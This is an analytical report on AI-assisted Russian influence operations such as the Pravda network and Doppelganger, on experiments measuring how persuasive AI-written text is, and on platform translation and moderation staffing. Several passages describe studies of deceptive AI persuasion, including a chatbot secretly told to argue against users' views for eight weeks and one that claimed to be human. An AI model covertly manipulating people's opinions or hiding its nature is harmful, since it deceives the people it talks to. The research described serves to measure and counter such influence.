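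Most of the growth came from adding sites. In the summer of 2023 each of the five sites published about 340 articles a day, while the 88 sites now average around 200 each. Output varies a lot from site to site. The English-language hub has published 2.4 million articles, and the Spanish, French, German and American editions have each published between 0.8 and 1.1 million. Together, the hub and these four editions account for roughly two-fifths of the total, in four languages.

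Other sites barely publish. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the non-profit American Sunlight Project, counted two days' output on ten randomly chosen sites. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 articles, more than the other nine combined. The site for Cameroon published five and the one for Guinea-Bissau three. A Basque site did not seem to carry anything specifically about the Basque Country. Readers could find the same articles on the English versions of the North Korean and Syrian sites.

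Even the number of languages is uncertain. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) refers to more than eighty languages and over 150 websites, almost twice CheckFirst's figures. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, had worked with CheckFirst on earlier counts, so both were looking at the same network. The gap in websites is easier to explain, because TigerWeb has changed its web addresses several times and redirected the old ones to the new ones. The American Sunlight Project found that 182 addresses led to only 97 distinct sites. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) counted more than 83 target countries and regions, and someone may later have reported these as languages, so CheckFirst's count of 47 languages seems safer.

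Targeting a new country does not always require a new language. The sites that the network launched for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Moldova in April 2024 were in Russian, probably to reach Russian-speaking minorities. Between December 2024 and early January 2025, it added 28 addresses, including some for content in Catalan, Galician, Basque and Welsh. Hardly any sponsor would have hired translators for Welsh, since most Welsh speakers can read the same propaganda in English. Automatic translation let the operators add Welsh even if they expected it to have little effect.

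The network may not have needed language models for any of this. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* cites round-the-clock publishing as a sign of automation and describes AI as a likely part of it, but any translation software can run around the clock. VIGINUM's examples from 2023 look more like the work of an older program. Translating a 500-word article with one of the better models of late 2025 cost about eight cents. At that price, translating the 6.8 million articles of that year would have cost about $540,000. The actual cost could be lower, because many of the texts are short Telegram posts and the operators may well have used something cheaper.

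### Who visits the Pravda sites

According to VIGINUM, the five Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The Spanish site had 55,000 and the French one 10,700. If they were still publishing at the summer's rate, that is about three visits per article. The French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers.

More recent traffic figures are far lower and can't be compared directly with VIGINUM's. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* gives 955 unique visitors a month for pravda-en.com, while VIGINUM's figure of 36,700 is for visits, which count the same person each time they return. More importantly, the network had by then moved its English edition to a new address, so the 955 are probably people who followed an old link. The site about NATO, which was at a current address, had 1,006 visitors a month. It published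 336 articles in the two days that the American Sunlight Project counted. At that rate it would publish about 5,000 articles a month and have one visitor for every five.

Readers can also come across the material on other websites. *Link by link* (2025), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside websites that had linked to a Pravda article in the year to July 2025. ISD examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of these pages, including articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. On just 3%, the writer explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation.

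These links are more useful to the operators than most of the sites' own traffic because they put the material in front of people who trust the outlet citing it. They also help the sites rank higher in search results. VIGINUM had already found that the French site did not rank well for general searches such as "France Ukraine" but could come first for a very specific query about the news. Publishing thousands of articles increases the chance that one matches a hurried journalist's search. High volume may therefore have some value even if hardly anyone visits the sites directly.

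Still, the links came from only about 900 websites in a year when the network published several million articles. ISD also counted some 22,000 likes, shares and comments on the pages that treated Pravda as credible, but people were responding to the whole page and may never have noticed the link. The American Sunlight Project suspects that the network's articles are meant for programs that collect training text for chatbots, not for people, which would make visitor numbers irrelevant.

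A story from February 2026 shows how little the operators need to do. The website of Radio Prima, a Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, published a short article claiming that Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the front was in a catastrophic state. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call. On 3 February, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels carried the story, and DFRLab found versions in 11 languages. Ukraine's government communications centre has estimated that Russian operations produce 63% of the content about Ukraine published outside the country. That estimate counts items rather than readers, so an operator can raise it by adding another site.

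### New languages and disposable accounts

Doppelganger has to work much harder to publish on social media. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* covers Doppelganger's activity on X from December 2024 to February 2025, along with Operation Undercut, a parallel campaign that specialises in video. DFRLab counted nine languages across four platforms, but its list names Polish twice, so it contains only eight.

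On X, 9,184 Doppelganger accounts published 10,066 posts of one type, a short message with four captioned pictures, so nearly every post needed its own account. By late February, X had suspended 95% of these accounts, and DFRLab had found no such post that drew a notable response from real users. If phone verification for each account cost 8 cents, the average price of a code in Russia, it cost about 80 times as much as machine translation of the post, at a tenth of a cent. Translating the message into ten more languages would have cost Doppelganger a penny, but it would have needed thousands more accounts to keep the message online.

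Some operators switched languages instead of adding them. DFRLab followed nine accounts that had posted in Turkish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian until autumn 2024. On 8 November, two days after Germany's governing coalition collapsed, they began to post in German. A count of every language these accounts had ever used would be five, but by the end they were posting in only one.

The campaigns reached more people on TikTok, where 24 accounts got 8.2 million views on 1,057 videos before TikTok removed most of them. Many of the videos had AI-generated narration, and the operators reused the same material in several languages. The German videos averaged about 6,100 views, while the Russian ones, which needed no translation, averaged about 11,100. Some of the views may be fake. The same stock comments in Russian, such as "It's a pleasure to follow you", appeared under many of the most popular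 videos, including French ones, and the accounts had only 14,402 followers between them.

People were still doing some of this work. The TikTok accounts almost never posted at weekends, and they stopped entirely from 29 December to 8 January, when Russians celebrate New Year and Orthodox Christmas. Doppelganger and Undercut apparently had staff who took holidays, even though a model could have translated the scripts at any time. Pravda's software, by contrast, publishes at all hours.

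Takedown reports from Meta and Google can't reliably show whether networks in general are publishing in more languages. Meta describes the countries that a network targeted and how many accounts it had, and Google lists the YouTube channels it has closed and the language of their videos. But the companies can report only what they have caught, and their rules and staffing change. If this year's reports mention more languages than last year's, the reason may be that moderators have learned to recognise propaganda in those languages.

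Takedown reports are more useful for checking an operation's reach. CyberScoop reported that Meta called Doppelganger, which buys advertising, the "most aggressively persistent" covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017, but that the company's analysts saw little sign that real users on its platforms were spreading links to the fake news outlets.

### Fewer posts on X

The American contractor Two Six Technologies found that covert accounts on X posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024, but the pro-Russian ones used more languages. This is the most direct evidence that operators have used AI for something other than posting more.

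Two Six Technologies trained machine learning models to find accounts that share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material, have no open link to either government, and are either automated or pretending to be someone else. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country every year. On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged fit this description, and the models caught 83% of the accounts that did. If these error rates stayed about the same from year to year, they would not cause the number of posts counted to halve.

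The models detect these accounts partly by their automated behaviour, and the accounts have been behaving more like people. If the best-disguised accounts now escape detection, the real number of posts may have fallen by less than half. The accounts left in the sample would then be the cruder ones, so the Two Six study would understate how much the operators have improved. Two Six also sells this kind of analysis, which gives it an interest in finding that adversaries are becoming more sophisticated.

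The finding about languages also depends on Two Six's inference that the accounts are "probably" using AI to translate. This is plausible, but an account can also add languages by reposting other people's messages, which requires no translation, and most of these accounts' posts are not original. Pro-Chinese accounts have shifted from Chinese towards English, which changes their audience but doesn't necessarily add a language.

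The accounts' other improvements had little to do with text. The share of original posts with pictures doubled for pro-Chinese accounts and rose even more for pro-Russian ones, while the length of original posts hardly changed. Operators also ran new campaigns from old accounts, which have a history that a model cannot give a new account, even if it can write in a local voice. One supposedly American account, created in 2024, shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, during the Armenian elections two years later.

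### What else changed

The war and elections explain some of the growth that people attribute to AI. Pravda launched sites for nearly every EU country before the European elections of June 2024, and its American site appeared the day before the US presidential election that November. DFRLab found surges on the French site when the possible deployment of French troops to Ukraine was in the news, and again when France arrested Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram. The network copies Russian war news, so it publishes more when there is more of it.

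Governments also gave operators a reason to expand. The EU began banning RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and later banned other Russian outlets. Copying their articles onto new sites gets around the bans, and Russian media would have had a reason to do this whatever translation cost. But on X, an operator who keeps losing accounts to suspensions may post less, however cheap the text is.

Better detection can raise a network's article count even when its output hasn't grown. CheckFirst's total for Pravda rose from 7 million to 15 million articles in 2026, partly because CheckFirst had rebuilt its collection and recovered articles it had missed. The difference of 8 million therefore overstates how much the network published in the few months between the two counts. The yearly figures in the rebuilt collection are a much better guide to the network's output.

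Some recent operations have no output from before AI to compare against. Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, in *The Infinite Slop Machine*, describe at least 29 YouTube channels that published more than 7,300 AI-generated videos about geopolitics between March and December 2025. These channels would probably not exist if someone had to film and edit each video. But the researchers could not establish why anyone was running them, and a business that makes money from clicks might produce the same videos as a government. Researchers did see a sharp rise in content from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, between September 2024 and May 2025, which they attributed to consumer AI tools. Its operators still have to get their fakes noticed, whatever model they use. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, they email the fakes to hundreds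 of newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate, hoping that a debunking will spread the story.

### Volume, languages and quality

Of the three possible responses to cheaper text, adding languages has the most evidence. A company that copies news automatically, a network of AI-written sites and several thousand accounts on X all added languages, though they otherwise have little in common. The war gave Russian operators a reason to reach more countries, but it does not explain why they would publish in Welsh.

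Changes in output varied with where the operators published. Output rose at DC Weekly and Pravda, which have their own websites and can post as much as they like. It fell on X, where extra posts help the platform find and suspend the accounts. This suggests that cheaper text greatly increases output mainly where operators can publish more with little expense or risk of suspension, and those places tend to have the fewest readers. The YouTube channels may be an exception, if their operators sought influence at all.

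There is less evidence that operators have spent their savings on better writing. DC Weekly's readers found the rewritten articles no more convincing than the copied ones, and the improvements on X were mostly in pictures and posting habits. Pravda's Georgian site, which opened in July 2024, publishes more than 100 articles a day, and Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* reports that many contain grammatical errors and unnatural phrasing. Better Georgian would have cost the operators at most a few cents an article, but they apparently did not think it was worth paying for.

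## Experiments on readers: whether cheap translated text persuades

The operators of Pravda's Georgian site may be right not to pay for better Georgian. A text's value to a sponsor is the number of people who read it multiplied by its effect on each reader's opinions, vote or conversations. Visitor counts and clicks give some idea of how many people read a text, but measuring its effect on them takes experiments, and few of those involve translation.

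### Real propaganda against GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real foreign propaganda with articles by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, so its results are a historical baseline rather than a guide to current models.

The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. The prompt contained a sentence or two stating the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. Each respondent read articles on two topics and rated how far they agreed with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. As a control, respondents also gave their opinions on the other four topics without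 reading articles about them.

| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| Better prompt and the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

The operator gained about three percentage points by having a fluent English speaker edit the prompt, and about two by having one discard the two failed articles. The 52.7% figure is less realistic because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best article on each topic, and an operator would have to run a survey to do the same. Picking the highest of three noisy scores also inflates the average.

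The originals contained typos and grammatical errors, possibly because the writers were not native speakers. Only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written and 38.7% found them trustworthy, yet reading them almost doubled agreement with their claims. This matters for translation because it shows that clumsy English can still persuade, at least in a survey. But most Americans had probably never thought about some of these claims, and the survey question repeated what participants had just read.

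GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as human propagandists in one experiment, and again when Wack and colleagues tested articles from DC Weekly. In both cases, the operator could save on writing with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

### The missing test of translation

A direct test would give some readers an article by a native writer and others a machine translation of an equivalent foreign article, then compare their opinions a few weeks later. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with propaganda, and the closest studies are on related questions.

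*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments run during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and these conversations shifted their preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports a shift of around ten percentage points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, larger than in the United States.

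So models can persuade people outside English-speaking countries. The experiments can't show whether models are less persuasive in Polish than in English, because the candidates and voters also differed between countries. Models also have plenty of Polish text to train on, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Kazakh. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

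*Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs for Persuasive Co-Writing* (2025) has a design that would suit a test of propaganda. Bilingual people used a language model to write advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund in both English and Spanish. Other participants then divided a sum of money between themselves and the charity, so the study measured donations and not just opinions. However, the writers could correct the model's Spanish, as in translation with review, whereas an operator who knows no Spanish has to publish what the model produces.

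Hiding a message's foreign origin may matter less than operators assume. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), researchers introduced an AI model to participants as either "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI", told them which country it came from, and had them discuss government surveillance or social media with it. The model's supposed nationality made no difference to how persuasive it was.

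Hiding the motive seems to matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants knew it was meant to persuade them. Both studies used chatbots, and readers might react more strongly to learning that a hostile government paid for a newspaper article. Still, the studies suggest that an operator gains less from perfect German than from a convincing reason for publishing the article.

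### What readers notice

Readers seem to lose more trust in a translation when it is awkward than when it is inaccurate. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study with 89 responses, participants saw a good machine translation of news, an awkward one, or a fluent but misleading one. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites the study as evidence that errors of fluency reduce trust more than errors of meaning. It also cites later work in which people used fluency to judge a translation's overall quality.

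The groups in the pilot had only about 30 people each, and participants knew they were reading machine translation. But the finding makes sense, because most readers never see the original. If it holds more widely, the move from older software to language models has removed most of the mistakes that reduce readers' trust in an operator, though many mistakes that don't reduce trust remain.

Experts can often tell when a machine wrote something in their language. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that their accuracy was above 87.6% in Chinese, English, Arabic, Italian and Russian, and lower in Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese. Much of the difference between the two groups came from encyclopedia-style text, which models imitate well because they were trained on so much Wikipedia. News articles were much easier to spot. Arabic tweets were difficult because they were short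 and came in four dialects. An operator who posts comments is therefore probably less likely to be detected than one who runs a fake newspaper.

Readers vary widely in how well they can tell AI text from human writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes five people who used language models daily and made one mistake on 300 English articles. It also describes a Japanese web survey in which participants recognised human writing as human only 31.5% of the time, while software that analysed the style of the same texts scored 99.8%. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025) mentions that German speakers were less likely than Americans to mistake AI text for human writing.

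*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries could not tell GPT-3's English tweets from real ones. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.92 when people had written them.

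Readers who suspect that a machine wrote a text may still be persuaded by it. In a 2025 experiment on immigration, a chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it changed both groups' opinions by the same amount.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Most recent experiments use conversations, in which a model can answer a person's objections. Until 2025 the results suggested that models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference.

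Newer models have been more persuasive than campaign advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Conversations in which the models argued against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

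*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with expert debaters and professional political canvassers in written conversations. The models moved people's views about five points more than the experts did, and also got people to give more money to charity, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026).

This changes the value of machine translation to an operator. The Internet Research Agency hired people who could manage an American persona for eight or more hours a day. It could now use a model that argues in English better than an American canvasser. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States, and a model that argues very well in English may be only competent in Armenian.

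Tailoring each message seems to add little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that fixed, AI-written messages changed people's views in three experiments with 4,829 participants. An operator who writes one decent message and translates it into ten languages may therefore lose little by not tailoring it.

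Facts may persuade more than flattery. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined how persuasion varied with the number of factual claims a model made, and prompts that call for information are now a standard technique. But when Chen, Kalla and Le tried the technique on GPT-4.1, the persuasive effect fell from 17 points to 13.

### What it costs to persuade one person

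The cost of persuading someone is the cost of reaching them divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind. If it costs $1 to get an article read and one reader in 50 is persuaded, each persuaded reader costs $50.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on immigration with American voters. A chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for a tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of the increase remained.

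To find out what it costs to start a conversation, the researchers spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Running the model added 5 cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68 each. At 0.05 people persuaded per conversation, that is $74 per person persuaded. The figure fell to $53 when they offered participants $1 and to $48 when they recruited from a paid survey panel.

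A YouTube ad view costs far less, about 5 cents at 2024 election prices. But the researchers assumed that only 1% of the effect measured in the survey would occur with ads in the real world. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked; the median was 14% and the highest 60%. At 1%, a 5-point effect shrinks to 0.05 points, so the cost is $100 per person persuaded.

They made no such deduction for the chatbot, although they acknowledged that this might overstate its effect. The table shows what happens when both methods lose the same share.

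| Share of the survey effect that survives | Effect after five weeks | Chatbot, per person persuaded | Advertisement, per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | $74 | $1 |
| 14% (experts' median) | 0.7 points | $526 | $7 |
| 1% (experts' minimum) | 0.05 points | $7,360 | $100 |

The published comparison takes the chatbot's $74 from the top row and the advertisement's $100 from the bottom row. The chatbot should lose less of its effect, because people who choose to chat are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to start. But if advertisements keep 1% of their effect, the chatbot has to keep at least 74% of its own to be cheaper. If advertisements keep 14%, the chatbot costs more even if it keeps all of its effect.

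The cost of persuasion also depends on how quickly the effect fades. The chatbot would have cost $28 per person persuaded instead of $74 if the effect had been measured right after the conversation, when it was still 13 points. Shifts in opinion in the election experiments faded at a similar rate. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift that Lin and colleagues measured remained weeks later. A sponsor who needs the effect to last until polling day has to pay for it close to the election, when advertising costs more, or pay repeatedly.

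The model accounts for only 5 cents of the $3.68, or 1.4%, and the other $3.63 goes on finding someone willing to talk. If a person earning $6 an hour had spent ten minutes on each conversation instead, the total would have been $4.63, or $93 per person persuaded, so using a model saves about a fifth. Making the model more persuasive reduces the cost per person persuaded more than making it cheaper. If newer models leave a lasting effect 50% larger, that cost falls from $74 to $49. This gain is substantial but small next to the experts' sixty-fold disagreement over how much of the effect survives.

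For articles, too, cheaper translation cuts the cost per reader substantially only when there are few readers. Doppelganger paid about $2.75 per click. If 1,000 people click on an article that cost $12 to translate, the translation adds 1.2 cents per reader, and making it free would cut the cost per reader by 0.4%. If only three people click, the translation adds $4 per reader, and making it free would cut the cost by more than half.

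Persuading people at scale is also difficult. The researchers' paid advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000, for roughly $4 million. A foreign operation may persuade fewer, since people are more willing to respond to a university.

### Why surveys overstate the effect

In a survey experiment, paid participants have to read an article or talk to a chatbot. Nobody presents the opposing argument, and researchers usually question participants within minutes. Outside the survey, most people never see the message, and those who do can scroll past it.

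For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, such as in conversations about jobs or money.

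Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers had another group of participants discuss basic income once with a chatbot that openly argued against them, as in a normal survey experiment. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point over the eight weeks and by 21 points after the one conversation.

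Many participants never received the message, even though the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks only a third had encountered a mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics for conversation. Even then, 40% never encountered a mention of basic income.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The estimated effect on people who received the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose habits gave the covert chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. A passing remark persuades weakly, and in a typical conversation the covert chatbot devoted only 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 for the open one.

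Raising the subject more often would have had a drawback, because participants with the covert version were already slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it.

An influence operation works under different conditions. Its operator can use a fake account to bring up Ukraine at any time, and cares less about losing a customer. But the account has no relationship with the people it addresses, and they can ignore it. The experiment covered one fairly obscure policy in one country, so the ten-to-one ratio may not hold for other policies or countries. It is within the experts' range, though. The covert effect was about 9% of the open one, compared with the experts' median of 14%.

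### Is influence limited by supply or demand?

The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier are the best-known sceptics about the effects of cheap AI text. They argue that there was already far more misleading material than anyone could read, and that people mostly seek out what fits their existing views. If demand and attention limit the effect of such material, producing more of it changes little.

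The sceptics have not denied the experimental results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the models are persuasive but thinks turning that into real-world influence may be harder. Campaigns have always had this problem. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

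Others think that a better supply of text also makes each message more effective. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that political actors can now shift attitudes just by producing large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without psychological profiling. Experiments on newer models support part of this argument, since their text persuades more than GPT-3's did for the same amount of a reader's attention. The experiments don't show that people would read a tenth article on the same subject, or that it would add much to the effect of the first nine.

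DiResta writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns affect public opinion is still an open question. Tadepalli, writing in November 2026, found strong effects in studies but no evidence of them in the real world. Linch reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...* (2026), but warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. The lack of real-world evidence is also weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because a covert campaign that shifted opinion by half a point would be very hard to detect.

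The sceptics seem to be right about volume. The case against them is stronger for conversation, where models now do better than trained people and foreign operators used to be at the greatest disadvantage. But fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid Meta advertisement became willing conversation partners, so for now demand looks like the tighter limit there too.

Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue that Russian operators mostly want to change what people talk about. They told Dean Jackson in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) about their study of 11 false stories that the Storm-1516 campaign spread about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. The stories contained words nobody had previously associated with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers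 could count the posts on X that mentioned both. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

That is a large share for an invented story about a shopping trip. But it counts posts rather than people, and it includes posts that mock or debunk the Cartier story, since they use the word too. The operators got this attention with only 11 stories in a year and a half, which social media influencers helped to spread. A human translator could have translated all of them in a few days.

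## Audits and official filings: how platforms and chatbots handle many languages

X now translates posts automatically, so an operator no longer has to translate them for users who can't read the original. According to Social Media Today, X began replacing Google Translate with Grok, its own AI model, in June 2025. At first users had to request a translation, but in late March 2026 X started translating foreign-language posts for Americans by default, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that it extended this worldwide on 7 April. Users can switch the feature off. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the purpose was "to give posts in any language global reach", as quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Auto-Translate feature rolling out worldwide on X (formerly known as Twitter)*.

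Other platforms offer something similar. Tech Digest mentions machine translation on Reddit, and YouTube can dub some videos automatically.

The operator saves very little on translation, which already cost only about a tenth of a cent per post. The saving on distribution could be much larger. Reaching Germans, Poles and Argentines used to require accounts with followers in each country, but one popular Russian account can now reach all of them. It may not even need foreign followers. Basenor's *Grok Now Auto-Translates X Posts*, a shop's blog post and so a weak source, reports that Grok also recommends translated posts to people who were not looking for them.

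X's translation has drawbacks for the operator. Translated posts carry a settings button, so an attentive reader can tell that an account posing as a neighbour in Leipzig is writing in Russian. X also translates posts by Ukrainian officials and fact-checkers, giving them the same free access to foreign readers.

### Evidence from ten countries

StopFake's *Grok’s automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation* presents monitoring results from 1 April to 30 June 2026 for Spain, Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. Despite the title, StopFake writes only that the feature "appears to have contributed" to wider reach, and it connects the feature to three incidents.

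One was a Storm-1516 story about Péter Magyar, who became Hungary's prime minister after the April election. It claimed his ex-wife had written a book accusing him of abusing children and animals, but no such book exists. A post in Russian got a million views, which StopFake attributes partly to automatic translation. But X's many Russian-speaking users could account for most of those views, and a post in Spanish also passed a million.

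The second incident is better evidence. A doctored video of a speech by Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared in more than 175 posts on X, and one post in Russian received over 20,000 likes. People commented on that post in other languages, so at least some foreigners saw it and probably read the translation, but StopFake did not count them. In the third incident, claims that had already circulated in Europe became more common in Argentina, and the feature "may have" helped spread them.

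False stories also crossed borders on platforms other than X. A manipulated video in which the king of Sweden refuses to shake Zelenskyy's hand turned up in six of the ten countries. One copy on YouTube got 1.1 million views, and others circulated on Facebook and Instagram.

The monitoring can't show how much reach the feature added, because it began only six days before the worldwide launch, leaving almost no earlier period for comparison. StopFake also dates the feature to late April, more than two weeks too late. X could answer the question by publishing how many views each post gets in translation. Outside researchers could try the method economists used on eBay and compare American users with everyone else during the days when only Americans had the feature, though that period was short. Given the eBay result, some increase in foreign readers on X would not be surprising.

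### How many moderators read Estonian

Platforms need people who can read what operators write. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many human moderators they have for each official EU language (DFRLab, *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023). A standard format for these reports has applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026 (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*).

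A Danish government centre collected the figures for the second half of 2025 in Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026). These are some of them:

| Language | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 308 | 1,321 | 1,088 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 36 |
| French | 704 | 421 | 55 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 43 |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 0 |
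| Hungarian | 62 | 28 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Latvian | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X has moderators for only 9 of the EU's 24 official languages. In an older filing, X said it hired specialists in the languages that appeared most often in the reports its moderators reviewed. Languages with few users generate few reports, so this policy leaves them without specialists.

The gap is smaller relative to population. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has about two Estonian speakers per million Estonians and eight German speakers per million Germans. For TikTok, the figures are about three and four. But an influence campaign can be as large in a small country as in a big one. Suppose an operator posts 10,000 messages in each language and a moderator needs a minute to judge each one. Meta's German speakers could review them in 15 minutes each, while its three Estonian speakers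 would need 56 hours each. Translating those 10,000 messages would cost the operator about $10.

In practice, moderators don't read a campaign post by post. X had suspended 95% of one set of Doppelganger accounts by February 2025, probably without needing many German speakers. The Danish centre found that 90% of the moderation decisions X takes on its own initiative concern illegal products, scams and fake accounts, with fake accounts making up most of them. Software can recognise a fake account in any language from when it was created, how it posts and which other accounts it resembles. Language matters more when an account behaves normally and only the content is suspicious.

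The staffing figures are rough. Some platforms count a moderator once for each language they speak, and few disclose how many hours their moderators work. Meta's Spanish total probably includes many people who mainly review posts from Latin America. The Danish centre's table lists 1,088 English-speaking moderators at X but only 1,059 moderators in total. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms it checked. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

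The law also doesn't require some data that would help estimate the cost of defence. Platforms don't have to report the language of the posts they moderate, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out, so outsiders can't calculate the workload per moderator. A College of Europe brief notes that the reporting rules mainly cover official languages. These don't include Russian, the language of the Pravda network's sites for the Baltic states.

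Outside Europe, staffing appears to be thinner still. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that, relative to the volume of content, languages of the Global South have on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X.

BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content* describes a small test in Latvia, in which the think tank Providus reported 21 items, including hate speech and disinformation, to several platforms. Facebook removed one without telling the person who had reported it, and the other 20 stayed up. Facebook acts on only 9 of every 100 items that users report as illegal across the EU, so a shortage of Latvian speakers may not explain the result. Providus would have had to report similar items in German to find out whether language made a difference.

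### Does cheap translation help the defenders as much?

Per post, machine translation probably helps platforms at least as much as it helps influence operations. A platform can translate an Estonian comment for the same tenth of a cent and show it to any of its English-speaking moderators, or have a model judge the original. Meta is moving in this direction. It says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

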